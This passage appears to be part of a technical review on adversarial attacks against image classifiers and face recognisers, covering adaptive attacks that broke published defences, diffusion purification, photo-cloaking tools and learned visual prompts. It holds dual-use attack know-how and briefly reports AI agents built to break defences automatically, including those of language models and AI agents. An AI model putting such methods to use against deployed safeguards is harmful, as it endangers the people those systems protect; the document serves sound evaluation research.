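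Developers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when Tramèr's team attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, it substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. In several cases, adding a new defence to adversarial training made the model less robust than adversarial training alone.

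Tramèr and colleagues chose one defence for each idea, so the thirteen were not a random sample. They published the result for every defence they selected, and did not choose defences according to whether they could break them.

#### Defences that do extra work for each image

A test-time defence can run an optimisation for each incoming image to clean the image or adjust the network. Croce and colleagues retested nine such defences in 2022. The table shows four of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

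| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Retested | Same network without the defence | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising layer (SODEF) | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Cleaning with a self-supervised task | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Cleaning with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The third column of figures is essential for judging these defences. The anti-adversary keeps 66.6% accuracy, but all of it comes from the adversarially trained network behind it. Four of the nine defences weakened a network that was already robust. Cleaning inputs with a generative model makes an unprotected network somewhat more robust, but adversarial training helps more and does not slow recognition.

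The evaluation of SODEF also shows how a standard tool can mislead. Its developers had computed AutoAttack images on the underlying network and transferred them to the defended one. In the retest, this method gave an accuracy of 60.9%. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so most of the transferred images were unchanged. Croce and colleagues instead transferred images that a version of PGD had altered to maximise the loss, and accuracy fell to 52.2%.

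#### Purification with diffusion models

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, is the best-known defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. It mixes the image x′ with random noise ε:

x_T = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · ε

The added noise is meant to overwhelm the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, restoring a natural-looking picture. A smaller α adds more noise, which removes more of the perturbation but also more of the original picture.

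An attacker has to deal with both the randomness and the long chain of steps. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Lee and Kim later defeated DiffPure and proposed an improved version. Lee and Kim tested their version only with the attack that had beaten the original, not with one designed to beat theirs.

Räber and colleagues tested a related defence, which compresses and reconstructs the image before classification. They attacked several compression methods in front of a ResNet50 network on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. At 4/255, accuracy was 5% with JPEG compression. With CRDR, a learned method, accuracy was 16% when CRDR was set to reproduce the image closely and 35% when it was set to fill in realistic detail. They conclude that realism itself makes the attack harder. But their attacks normally took only ten steps, whereas Zhang and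 colleagues used hundreds, so stronger attacks may lower these figures. Invented detail is also a greater risk in face recognition than in classifying ImageNet photographs, because it could change the identity.

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested newer diffusion defences, applied to images before they reached Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. The model had to choose the correct product from five on a shop page, and the attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change. The table gives the share of correct choices on 60 attacked pages.

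| Defence | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion, two noise levels | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion, two levels, stronger noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression lost most of its effect once the attacker computed the perturbation through it. Diffusion kept much more of its effect but lowered performance on unaltered pages by three to five percentage points. Lin and colleagues treat the last column as an upper limit on robustness. The adaptive attack averaged over only two random draws at each step, while Zhang and colleagues found that their attack on a different random defence kept improving as the number of draws rose to about 100.

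### How long the defences lasted

Some defences failed within months or even hours of their release.

| Defence | Made public | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Seven defences accepted for ICLR 2018 | by early 2018 | February 2018 |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | August 2024 | November 2024 |
| SABRE, third version | 24–27 May 2024 | 27 May 2024 |

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) dates the 2018 attacks to a conference three months after ICLR, but Athalye and colleagues had released them before ICLR. SABRE's developers published a fourth version on 4 June 2024. PGD raised this version's accuracy to 100%. Carlini therefore reversed the direction of PGD's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

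These intervals mostly measure how long it took before somebody tried. The third version of SABRE lasted less than a day once Carlini had it. Five years without an attack is not evidence that a defence is stronger. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective. They also found 211 papers with code that described distinct defences, many of which have probably never faced an independent attack.

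Adversarial training is different because researchers have attacked it repeatedly since 2017. Stronger attacks have lowered its measured accuracy somewhat but have not removed the protection, which is some evidence that it is robust. Zhang and colleagues single it out as the exception among defences supported by experiments rather than mathematical guarantees.

### AI agents that break defences

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can now produce these attacks. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a limit on how much they change, set at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code or independent versions of it, and 24 that teachers had rewritten as exercises.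 A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

The agents worked through four tasks, as a human expert would. The best agent in the study's first version, from March 2025, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 defences and a many-step attack on 11, or about 21% of the 51. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed the wrong way, the agent never found a fix. It also failed on all 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

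Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported in the conference version that, by July 2025, Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences. A combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises, so much of the remaining difficulty comes from untidy research code rather than the defences themselves. Later models are much better at long programming tasks, so the share of research defences they can break is probably higher now.

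Breaking a defence on this benchmark does not always show that the underlying method fails, since some of the implementations are simplified or use poor settings. The models could also have learned from published attacks on some of the defences. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

Attacks on language models have made similar progress. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and the paper proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attack that adapts to defences of AI agents and outperformed earlier adaptive attacks against most of those defences. If this works equally well for images, developers could attack a new defence on the day they finish it, which would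 remove most of the long wait for somebody to try. Criminals could also use the same agents at the same price.

### Photographs that people alter to protect themselves

Fawkes and LowKey are programs that use poisoning, rather than evasion, to help people who do not want companies to recognise them from photographs on the web. The user adds a faint perturbation to each picture before posting it, so a company that collects the pictures stores a misleading record of the user's face. An ordinary photograph taken later should not match that record. By 2021, people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

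Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that such protection cannot last. The user chooses the perturbation once, before posting the picture, and the company keeps a copy. The perturbation then has to work against every recogniser that anyone later applies to the picture, including those trained on Fawkes's output and those that use techniques not yet invented. The company can wait for better recognisers and run the old pictures through them, without needing to know that they were perturbed.

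An attacker who wants to get past a recogniser can study it before acting, whereas someone who alters a photograph before publishing it has to act first. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there will be no arms race, because users can improve the perturbation on future pictures but not on those they have already published.

A revised version of *Ulixes* (2020), which describes a rival program, accepts the finding that both Fawkes and LowKey fail if the company waits, and argues for developing protection that does not rely on poisoning. But this does not answer the main objection, because a photograph altered to dodge recognition directly also cannot be changed once somebody has copied it. A better reply might be that some people need protection only for a few months, or only from companies that will not go back over old pictures, although users cannot know how long their protection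 will last.

More recent tests also suggest that these perturbations are fragile. In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined four methods meant to stop people from using DreamBooth to teach an image generator a particular person's face. None still protected the person after simple smoothing filters or diffusion purification. These methods target face generation, not face recognition. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) worked with face recognisers, including ArcFace, and found that a simple filter for removing fine detail weakened adversarial noise. They did not test Fawkes or LowKey.

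Attackers can adapt to such a filter if a bank uses it. The filter may be enough for a company with a collection of old photographs, because the people in them can no longer change how they appear. The same applies to someone who walks past a camera in face paint, if the operator keeps the recording and searches it again years later.

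## Can one learned pattern added to every image make a model robust?

Adversarial training makes a recogniser less accurate, and diffusion purification can multiply the time it takes to process an image. A pixel prompt, an idea that began as an attack, doesn't inherently have either drawback. The developer learns one pattern in advance and adds it to every image before it enters the fixed network. The 37,632 additions for a 112 by 112 pixel face take almost no time.

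### From hijacking networks to helping them

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein took six networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and made them do other tasks without changing their weights. In one test, they put a small picture of one to ten squares in the middle of a larger image and learned a pattern for the frame around it. The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the numbers, so the answer "white shark" meant three squares. Each network needed only one frame for all the pictures and counted correctly at least 97.6% of the time. With other frames, the networks read handwritten digits with 95.0% to 97.5% accuracy and classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 58.6% to 69.1% accuracy.

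Elsayed and colleagues called this adversarial reprogramming, because an attacker could use it to steal computing time from a public service. Adversarial training gave almost no protection, since a network trained that way still classified 97.5% of the digits correctly when reprogrammed.

The pattern seems to rely mainly on what the network has already learned. Five of the six networks with random weights reached only 10% to 45% accuracy on the digit test, but the sixth reached 93%. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) mentions badly scaled random weights as a possible reason for the low scores.

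Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, used the same kind of calculation to design stickers, one for each class, that make objects easier for a classifier to recognise. A sticker covering 5% of an ImageNet picture raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points on images degraded by effects such as noise or fog. With a printed sticker, a classifier recognised a toy racing car in 83% of poses, up from 22%. But choosing the right sticker requires already knowing the object's class, and nobody in these tests was trying to counteract the sticker.

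The term "visual prompt" for such patterns comes from Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*. They learned one pattern per dataset, usually a 30-pixel-wide frame with 69,840 adjustable values, added to a 224 by 224 pixel image. Their main model was CLIP, which matches pictures with text. Over 12 datasets, the prompts raised CLIP's mean accuracy from 54.2% to 78.2%. Training a new final layer instead gave 83.1%.

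The benefit varied widely. Accuracy on photographs of house numbers rose from 5.1% to 88.4%, while accuracy on pet breeds fell from 85.9% to 85.0%. Bahng and colleagues suggest that a prompt helps most when the images differ from those the model was trained on. If so, an ordinary prompt would do little for a face recogniser, which already works on faces. Bahng and colleagues also call their prompts robust, by which they mean robust to images from new hospitals, regions or cameras, not to an attacker.

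### The attacker's calculation in reverse

Let L be the loss, which is high when the network f gives a wrong answer, and y the correct class. To learn an ordinary prompt p, the developer solves

min over p of the average over all training images of L(f(x + p), y)

The attacker solves

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

Learning the prompt p and computing the adversarial perturbation δ both keep the model's weights fixed and use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The defender uses it to reduce the loss, and the attacker uses it to increase the loss. The attacker can tailor δ to a single image, while the same p has to work for every image. But p can be much larger than δ. It doesn't need to be hidden, so it has no perturbation budget and is limited only by the range of valid pixel values.

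Minimising the ordinary loss does nothing about attacks. For that, the developer has to include the attacker in the training:

min over p of the average of [ λ · L(f(x + p), y) + max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ + p), y) ]

λ sets the weight given to accuracy on unaltered images. This is adversarial training in which only p is updated. The attack in the formula takes the prompt into account, but the attacks in some versions do not. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) describes a prompt for CLIP whose training attacks do not depend on the prompt, so training never includes an attacker who knows about it.

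### Why a fixed pattern gives so little protection

Suppose the developer has published the pattern p. The defended model is

g(x) = f(x + p)

An attacker who adds δ to the image obtains

g(x + δ) = f((x + p) + δ)

and the gradient is

∇g(x) = ∇f(z), computed at z = x + p

So the defended model g is also differentiable. The attacker adds p to the image before computing each gradient, which takes one line of code. The perturbation budget stays the same. Apart from rounding and clipping at the ends of the colour range, attacking the defended model at x is the same problem as attacking the original model at x + p.

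The pattern therefore helps only if the network is harder to fool at x + p than at x. Let m(z) be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. By the linear estimate used earlier for FGSM, an attack with budget ε lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, written ‖∇m‖₁. The correct answer survives if

m(x + p) / ‖∇m(x + p)‖₁ > ε

With a budget of 8/255, three invented cases show what this requires.

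| | Margin | Sum of absolute gradients | Change needed to fool the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 4 | 1,000 | 1.0/255 |
| Pattern that blunts all scores | 0.5 | 50 | 2.6/255 |
| Pattern that keeps the classes apart | 4 | 100 | 10.2/255 |

The pattern in the second row makes the network 20 times less sensitive, but it also removes most of the difference between the classes, so the attack still succeeds. A pattern bright enough to turn every image white would leave the attacker nothing to change, but it would also erase everything the network uses to recognise them. To be useful, one pattern has to shift every image to a point where the network is less sensitive but can still tell the classes apart.

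No added pattern can make a linear model robust, because the gradients are the same everywhere and the pattern p only adds a constant to each score. Elsayed and colleagues made the same point about reprogramming, where a pattern can push a linear model towards one class or another but cannot change how it processes the image. Deep networks are not linear, so the derivation does not rule out a pattern that makes them robust. But the pattern cannot create new regions of low sensitivity in the network, so all the protection has to come from regions that already exist.

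Indirect evidence suggests that a pattern shared by many images can exploit much less of what a network responds to than a pattern made for one image. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained new networks on pictures whose labels matched only the perturbation, not the visible content. The pictures came from ten groups of ImageNet classes, and the perturbations had an L2 size of 6.0. When each picture had its own perturbation, the new network classified 74.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. When all the pictures with the same label shared one perturbation, it classified 23.2% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A prompt can be larger than these small attack perturbations, but it also has to work for every image.

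### Universal adversarial prompts

Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether such a pattern exists. They used the adversarial objective above to learn prompts for a ResNet18 network that had been trained on CIFAR-10 without any defence. The budget was 8/255 in both training and testing.

| Prompt | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under PGD with 10 steps | Under PGD with 100 steps |
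|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.92% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 94.48% | 0% | 0% |
| Universal adversarial | 27.75% | 16.9% | 16.7% |
| Class-wise, trained separately | 19.69% | 13.91% | 13.58% |
| Class-wise, trained jointly | 57.57% | 34.75% | 33.63% |

The ordinary prompt doesn't hurt accuracy, but it doesn't make the model robust either. The universal adversarial prompt raises robust accuracy to 16.9% but lowers standard accuracy by 67 percentage points. A program that answered "cat" to every picture would score 10% on both measures, since no attack could change its answer. The universal adversarial prompt's robust accuracy is therefore only about seven points higher than that of a program that ignores the image.

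The ordinary prompt had the same dimensions and lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so the damage comes from training the prompt for robustness, not from adding a pattern to the image. Chen and colleagues conclude that a single pattern has too little capacity to counter perturbations that an attacker fits to each image. This agrees with the derivation, but results from one network and one small dataset cannot show that every universal prompt must fail.

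### One prompt for each class

The obvious way to add capacity is to learn several patterns. Chen and colleagues learned one for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so that the cat prompt only has to help with cats. The system does not know in advance whether an image shows a cat, so it has to choose a prompt:

1. Make ten copies of the image and add a different prompt to each.
2. Run all ten through the network.
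3. From the copy with the cat prompt, take the cat score, from the copy with the dog prompt, take the dog score, and so on.
4. Answer with the class whose score is highest.

Prompts trained separately did worse than the universal prompt. The cat prompt was trained only on pictures of cats, and the easiest way to classify those correctly is to use a pattern that makes the network output "cat" for any picture. When the cat prompt is added to a picture of a dog, it therefore produces a high cat score, which may be the highest score overall. Chen and colleagues compare such a prompt to the trigger pattern in a backdoor attack.

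Park and colleagues make a universal perturbation that causes a model to classify every image as a bird by minimising the loss for the label "bird" over pictures of all kinds. A class-wise prompt for birds is learned in the same way, apart from the budget and the choice of pictures. When magnified, some of the universal perturbations contain recognisable birds or dog heads.

Chen and colleagues therefore trained the ten prompts together and added three losses. In the formulas, fᵢ is the score for class i, pᵢ is the prompt for that class, and y is the correct class.

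| Added loss | What it penalises | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | another class winning the comparison in step 4 | highest fₖ(x + pₖ) − f_y(x + p_y), for k ≠ y |
| Mismatch | a wrong prompt pulling the image towards its own class | fᵢ(x + pᵢ) − f_y(x + pᵢ), for i ≠ y |
| Match | the correct class scoring higher with a wrong prompt than with its own | highest f_y(x + pₖ) − f_y(x + p_y), for k ≠ y |

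Each loss stops falling once the difference reaches −0.1, so training stops optimizing for images that are already safe. The mismatch loss, the one that directly targets the backdoor effect, contributes most.

| Losses added | Unaltered images | PGD with 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.69% | 13.91% |
| Selection | 22.72% | 13.01% |
| Mismatch | 40.01% | 25.40% |
| Match | 17.44% | 11.78% |
| Selection and mismatch | 57.03% | 32.39% |
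| All three | 57.57% | 34.75% |

The final system still misclassifies 42% of unaltered images, compared with 5% for the network alone. Its advantage over three earlier test-time defences is speed. Chen and colleagues report that it takes 1.4 times as long as the undefended network, presumably because the ten copies run as one batch, while the earlier defences took at least 59 times as long. Two of those defences had higher robust accuracy, however, at 50.6% and 40.3%.

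### Did the attack include the prompts?

The 34.75% figure is only meaningful if the attacker took the prompts into account, and the paper leaves this unclear. It defines robust accuracy as accuracy on prompted adversarial examples made "against the victim model θ", where θ is the fixed network without prompts. Read literally, this means the attacker computed each perturbation on the bare network, and the system added the prompts afterwards. But the training objective includes the prompt in the attack, so the attacks used for testing may have included it too. Even then, the attacker may have used the prompt for the correct class and skipped the selection step.

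Selection would not be much of an obstacle. The whole system gives each class the score

Fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x + pᵢ)

and an attacker can raise the highest wrong score relative to the correct one:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ highest Fₖ(x + δ) − F_y(x + δ), for k ≠ y ]

Every score in this formula has a usable gradient. The attack needs ten passes through the network per step instead of one, but this takes very little compute on CIFAR-10. The three added losses are computed only on unaltered images, so they provide no training against such an attack either.

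In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) retested the class-wise prompts as a baseline for their own defence. They also used ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, and ran AutoAttack at 8/255. The last row of the table gives their result for blurred images with no prompt.

| System | Attack | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
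| Class-wise prompts, original selection | AutoAttack | 52.17% | 32.26% |
| Class-wise prompts, chosen by the network's first answer | AutoAttack | 92.67% | 0.61% |
| Class-wise prompts, retrained | 40 steps, computed through the prompt | 77.74% | 0.01% |
| Gaussian blur, no prompts | AutoAttack | 70.57% | 25.92% |

The first row may not confirm the original result, although it appears to. Xu and colleagues treat an attacker who has obtained the prompts as a separate, adaptive case, which suggests that they computed the AutoAttack images on the network without the prompts. The blur result also suggests this, because blurring raised the undefended network's accuracy from 0% to 25.92%, as one would expect if the attacker did not know about it. Much of the 32.26% may therefore come from disturbing a finely tuned perturbation, which a blur does almost as well while keeping accuracy on unaltered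 images 18 points higher.

In the third row, the attacker knew the prompts, and the defence failed completely. This is strong evidence against class-wise prompts on an ordinary network, but it does not directly test the 2022 system. Xu and colleagues had retrained the prompts, and the much higher accuracy on unaltered images shows that they had learned different patterns. Their attack also used the prompt for the correct class instead of going through the selection step. An attack on the original prompts, with selection included, would show whether the 2022 system also fails.

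#### Prompts for waves instead of pixels

The defence proposed by Xu and colleagues first uses the Fourier transform to split an image into waves of different frequencies. The amplitude (strength) of each wave mostly carries texture, and its phase (position) mostly carries shape. The defence learns a phase pattern and an amplitude pattern for each class, and adds the pair for the class that the network first predicts.

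On the ordinary ResNet18, this method kept 37.34% accuracy under AutoAttack. A universal version, with one pair of patterns for all images, kept 31.81% and still classified 87.54% of unaltered images correctly. That is far better than the universal pixel prompt, but Xu and colleagues report no adaptive test of the universal version. They did retrain the class-wise version to resist an attacker who knew the patterns, and it kept 27.95% accuracy against that attacker with 20 attack steps and 17.64% with 40. Its accuracy would probably fall further with several hundred steps, given how much it fell when the number doubled.

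Xu and colleagues also added their patterns to an adversarially trained ResNet18. The combination had 47.04% accuracy against the 40-step adaptive attack. The network alone had 44.94%, but against AutoAttack, which is usually harder to withstand than a plain 40-step attack. As with the anti-adversary defence, most or all of the robustness seems to come from the adversarially trained network.

Class-wise pixel prompts also depend heavily on the network they were made for. When Xu and colleagues moved them from ResNet18 to a larger network, WideResNet28-10, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell to 10.24%, which is no better than guessing. With the wave patterns, accuracy was 87.83% after the move. An operator using pixel prompts would have to train new ones after every model update.

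### Prompts on a network that is already robust

If a prompt can only use what the network already has, it makes sense to start with a robust network. In *Exploring Visual Prompting*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) took networks adversarially trained on ImageNet and learned ordinary prompts to adapt them to eight other datasets, including ones of flowers, textures, traffic signs and satellite images. They then attacked the prompted networks with FGSM.

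Prompts learned on robust networks inherited some of the networks' robustness, while those learned on standard networks had none. The standard networks' prompts looked like random noise, but the robust networks' prompts contained recognisable shapes and textures.

Li and colleagues measure adversarial accuracy only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so a model that misclassifies nearly all unaltered images can still score well. Multiplying their adversarial accuracy by the accuracy on unaltered images gives robust accuracy as a share of all images, which can be compared with the other figures here. The table shows four cases without Li and colleagues' further improvements.

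| Dataset and robust source network | Unaltered images | Share of those that survive FGSM | Robust accuracy over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18, random label mapping | 3.53% | 75.07% | 2.7% |
| Flowers, ResNet50, iterative label mapping | 17.70% | 34.36% | 6.1% |
| Pets, ResNet50, iterative label mapping | 27.15% | 38.53% | 10.5% |
| Satellite images, ResNet50, iterative label mapping | 58.12% | 47.32% | 27.5% |

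Label mapping assigns an ImageNet class to stand for each new class, as when the shark class stood for images with three squares. Random mapping fixes these pairs before training, and iterative mapping revises them as the prompt improves.

Li and colleagues also propose prompt boundary loosening, which puts the network's 1,000 outputs into groups and keeps only the highest score in each. A new class can then draw on several old ones. This usually raised accuracy on unaltered images by a few points. The highest robust accuracy after conversion is about 33%, for satellite images on a Wide-ResNet50-2 network.

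They also tried adversarially training the prompt while keeping the robust ResNet50 fixed. The converted robust accuracy rose from 6.1% to 8.6% for flowers but fell from 10.5% to 9.2% for pets, and training took about six times as long.

A prompted network that withstands the single step of FGSM may fail against PGD with the same budget, so these figures are best read as upper limits on robustness. The finding that robustness carries over is still plausible, since the source networks had learned it against stronger attacks. But that robustness came from a full round of adversarial training, so the prompt does not remove the need for such training.

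### What changes when the task is comparing faces

No published study appears to have tested a pixel prompt as a defence for face matching. Learned patterns and prompts for faces exist, but for other tasks. *Open-Set Video-based Facial Expression Recognition with Human Expression-sensitive Prompting* (2024) adds learned pixel changes to the parts of a face that show emotion, *Visual Prompt Flexible-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing* (2023) deals with liveness checks, and *Affective Faces for Goal-Driven Dyadic Communication* (2023) studies faces in conversation. What follows is inference from the classifier experiments and from how recognisers work.

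A recogniser has no class scores, so the objective has to use similarity. With one universal prompt on both photographs, the similarity of an incoming image x to a reference r is

s_p(x, r) = cos(f(x + p), f(r + p))

The attacker can alter x but not the stored r. With match threshold τ, the developer could look for the pattern p that minimises the sum of two averages:

- over pairs showing the same person, the largest value of max(0, τ − s_p(x + δ, r)) that an attacker can reach within the budget, which penalises successful dodging
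- over pairs showing different people, the largest value of max(0, s_p(x + δ, r) − τ), which penalises successful impersonation

The derivation for classifiers also applies to face recognition without changes. An attacker who knows p can compute the gradient of cos(f(x + δ + p), f(r + p)) and still use the full perturbation budget. To make the model robust, p therefore has to move images into a region where embeddings are less sensitive to perturbations but still differ between people.

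In practice, the operator also needs the original photographs of everyone enrolled to compute f(r + p). An operator who kept only the embeddings would have to add the prompt to the incoming image alone, and train the prompt so that the resulting embedding matches stored embeddings made without it.

#### How a useless prompt can look robust

Every image contains the same pattern, so the embeddings may all shift in the same direction. Suppose for simplicity that the prompt adds 0.5 to each of the three numbers in the earlier example with Anna and Ben. The similarities to Anna's passport photograph then change as follows.

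| Photograph compared with Anna's passport | Without prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, new photograph | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ben, a stranger | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Anna, altered so as not to match | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Ben, altered so as to match Anna | 0.64 | 0.89 |

With the prompt, the dodging attack fails at the old threshold of 0.6, but Ben's unaltered photograph now matches Anna's passport too. A tester who measured only dodging would miss this false match and report a complete success. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.85 to reject Ben, all four decisions are the same as they were without the prompt. Anyone testing a face prompt therefore has to reset the threshold to keep the same false match rate before measuring attacks.

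#### Why class-wise prompts do not fit

Chen and colleagues got their best results with prompts for known classes. In face recognition, each person is a class, and almost none of the people a system is used on appear in its training data. A new person's prompt would have to be learned at enrolment, often from a single photograph.

Anna's prompt could also make her easier to impersonate. At a passport check, the system would add it to the image of anyone who presents her passport. If the prompt behaves like the backdoor triggers in the CIFAR-10 experiment, it would make the system judge Ben's face to be more similar to Anna's. Such patterns may be harder to make for faces than for ten classes of objects. Tong and colleagues computed universal patterns for dodging in 2021 but described effective universal impersonation as an open problem. But their patterns were limited to part of the image,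 such as the area of a pair of glasses, while a prompt can cover all of it.

Using a separate prompt for each person is impractical for identification at this scale. Trying every prompt in a gallery of 12 million people takes 12 million passes through the network per search, while an undefended system needs one pass and then compares embeddings. At one millisecond per pass, a search would take more than three hours. Each full-image prompt has 37,632 values, about 73 times as many as a 512-number embedding. The mismatch loss covers 90 combinations of prompt and wrong class on CIFAR-10, and would cover about 144 trillion with 12 million people.

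The system could save time by using only the prompt of the most similar person, just as Xu and colleagues use only the prompt for the class the network first predicts. But then a successful attack on that first comparison also makes the system choose the wrong prompt. With this shortcut, the class-wise pixel prompts kept 0.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A universal prompt avoids these problems, but it still has to protect people it was not trained on. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) found that when prompts for models that combine images and text were adversarially trained, robustness deteriorated on classes outside the training set, even as the loss under attack kept falling or stayed level on the training classes. It attributes this to the model learning to undo the particular perturbations that the attack produces for the training classes. A face prompt could fail in the same way and still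 look robust to a developer who tests it only on people in the training set.

The remaining option is to add a prompt to an adversarially trained recogniser. The prompt would then have to restore the accuracy lost through adversarial training without losing the protection. The CIFAR-10 results are not encouraging. The adversarially trained ResNet18 classified 84.22% of unaltered images correctly without a prompt, 84.28% with the class-wise pixel prompts and 84.34% with the wave patterns.

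## Do learned prompts inside the network do better?

A pixel pattern can only change the input to a fixed network. Prompt tokens mix with the network's intermediate results, so they have more influence over how it processes the image. Researchers have tested them mainly on two kinds of image classifier, vision transformers and CLIP.

### Tokens, attention and CLIP

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear step, the patch embedding, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and the network adds information about the patch's position. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the others and comes to represent the whole image. ViT-B, the size used in most of these experiments, has 12 layers, 768 numbers per token and 86 million parameters.

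Each layer passes information between tokens through attention. It computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using these weights and updates the token with the result.

CLIP has an image encoder, often a vision transformer, and a text encoder. Its developers trained the two together on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, the user embeds phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. Face identification works in much the same way, but compares the photograph with a gallery of enrolled people instead of a set of phrases.

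To add prompt tokens, the developer inserts learned vectors among the image tokens and keeps the trained weights fixed. Input prompts enter once, before the first layer. Layer prompts, also known as prefix tuning, add newly learned vectors to the keys and values in every layer. If a is the share of a token's attention that goes to the prompts, the result of the attention step is

(1 − a) · (weighted average of the image values) + a · (weighted average of the prompt values)

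The prompts can therefore weaken the image patches' contribution and add their own. The share a also depends on the image, whereas a pixel pattern is the same for every image. The developer directly controls input prompts only in the first layer, because the frozen network computes their keys and values after that. Layer prompts give the developer direct control in all 12 layers, so they change the features much more.

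### An attack that leaves out the prompt

Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, learned prompts for CIFAR-10 on a frozen ViT-B that had been trained without any defence. They first used two established methods, standard adversarial training and TRADES, and computed the training attacks on the network without its prompts. They then tested the result with two PGD attacks, one using the gradient of the loss for the network alone, f(x), and the other using the gradient for the network with its prompts θ, f(θ, x).

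| Training method and prompts | Unaltered images | FGSM without the prompts | PGD without the prompts | PGD with the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, input prompts | 93.21% | 78.92% | 87.62% | 1.15% |
| Adversarial training, layer prompts | 94.84% | 82.49% | 90.3% | 3.04% |
| TRADES, input prompts | 89.79% | 79.65% | 84.87% | 1.01% |
| TRADES, layer prompts | 92.64% | 85.93% | 89.65% | 3.17% |

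PGD ran for ten steps in both cases. The results tables omit the perturbation budget, so these figures can be compared with each other but not with those of other studies.

Eskandar and colleagues attribute the collapse to obfuscated gradients. They point to two of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues listed: one-step FGSM does more damage than ten-step PGD, and a black-box attack does more damage than the supposedly white-box one.

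A simpler explanation, that the first attack targeted the wrong function, fits the figures better. The deployed system is f(θ, x), and the network without its prompts was only a surrogate for it. The deployed system's gradient was usable, since ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to about 1% without BPDA or any other workaround. Attacking a surrogate would also explain both warning signs. Attacks with many steps tend to overfit the surrogate, so they can transfer less well than a single step, and training had prepared the prompts for perturbations of this kind. An attack that queries the full system can easily beat one that leaves out the prompts.

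The distinction affects the remedy. If the gradients were obfuscated, adversarial training through the prompts would also work poorly, because it needs those gradients to find strong attacks. If the attack was instead computed on the network without its prompts, the developer only has to include them when computing the attack.

### Training against the right attack

That is how ADAPT, the method Eskandar and colleagues propose, works. At each training step, it attacks the network with the current prompts in place and then minimises

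L(f(θ, x), y) + λ · L_adv

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. In the cross-entropy version, L_adv is the ordinary classification loss on the attacked image. In the KL version, L_adv penalises any difference between the predictions for the attacked and unaltered images. ADAPT trains layer prompts, the patch embedding and the final classifier, which together have about 820,000 values, or 1% of the network.

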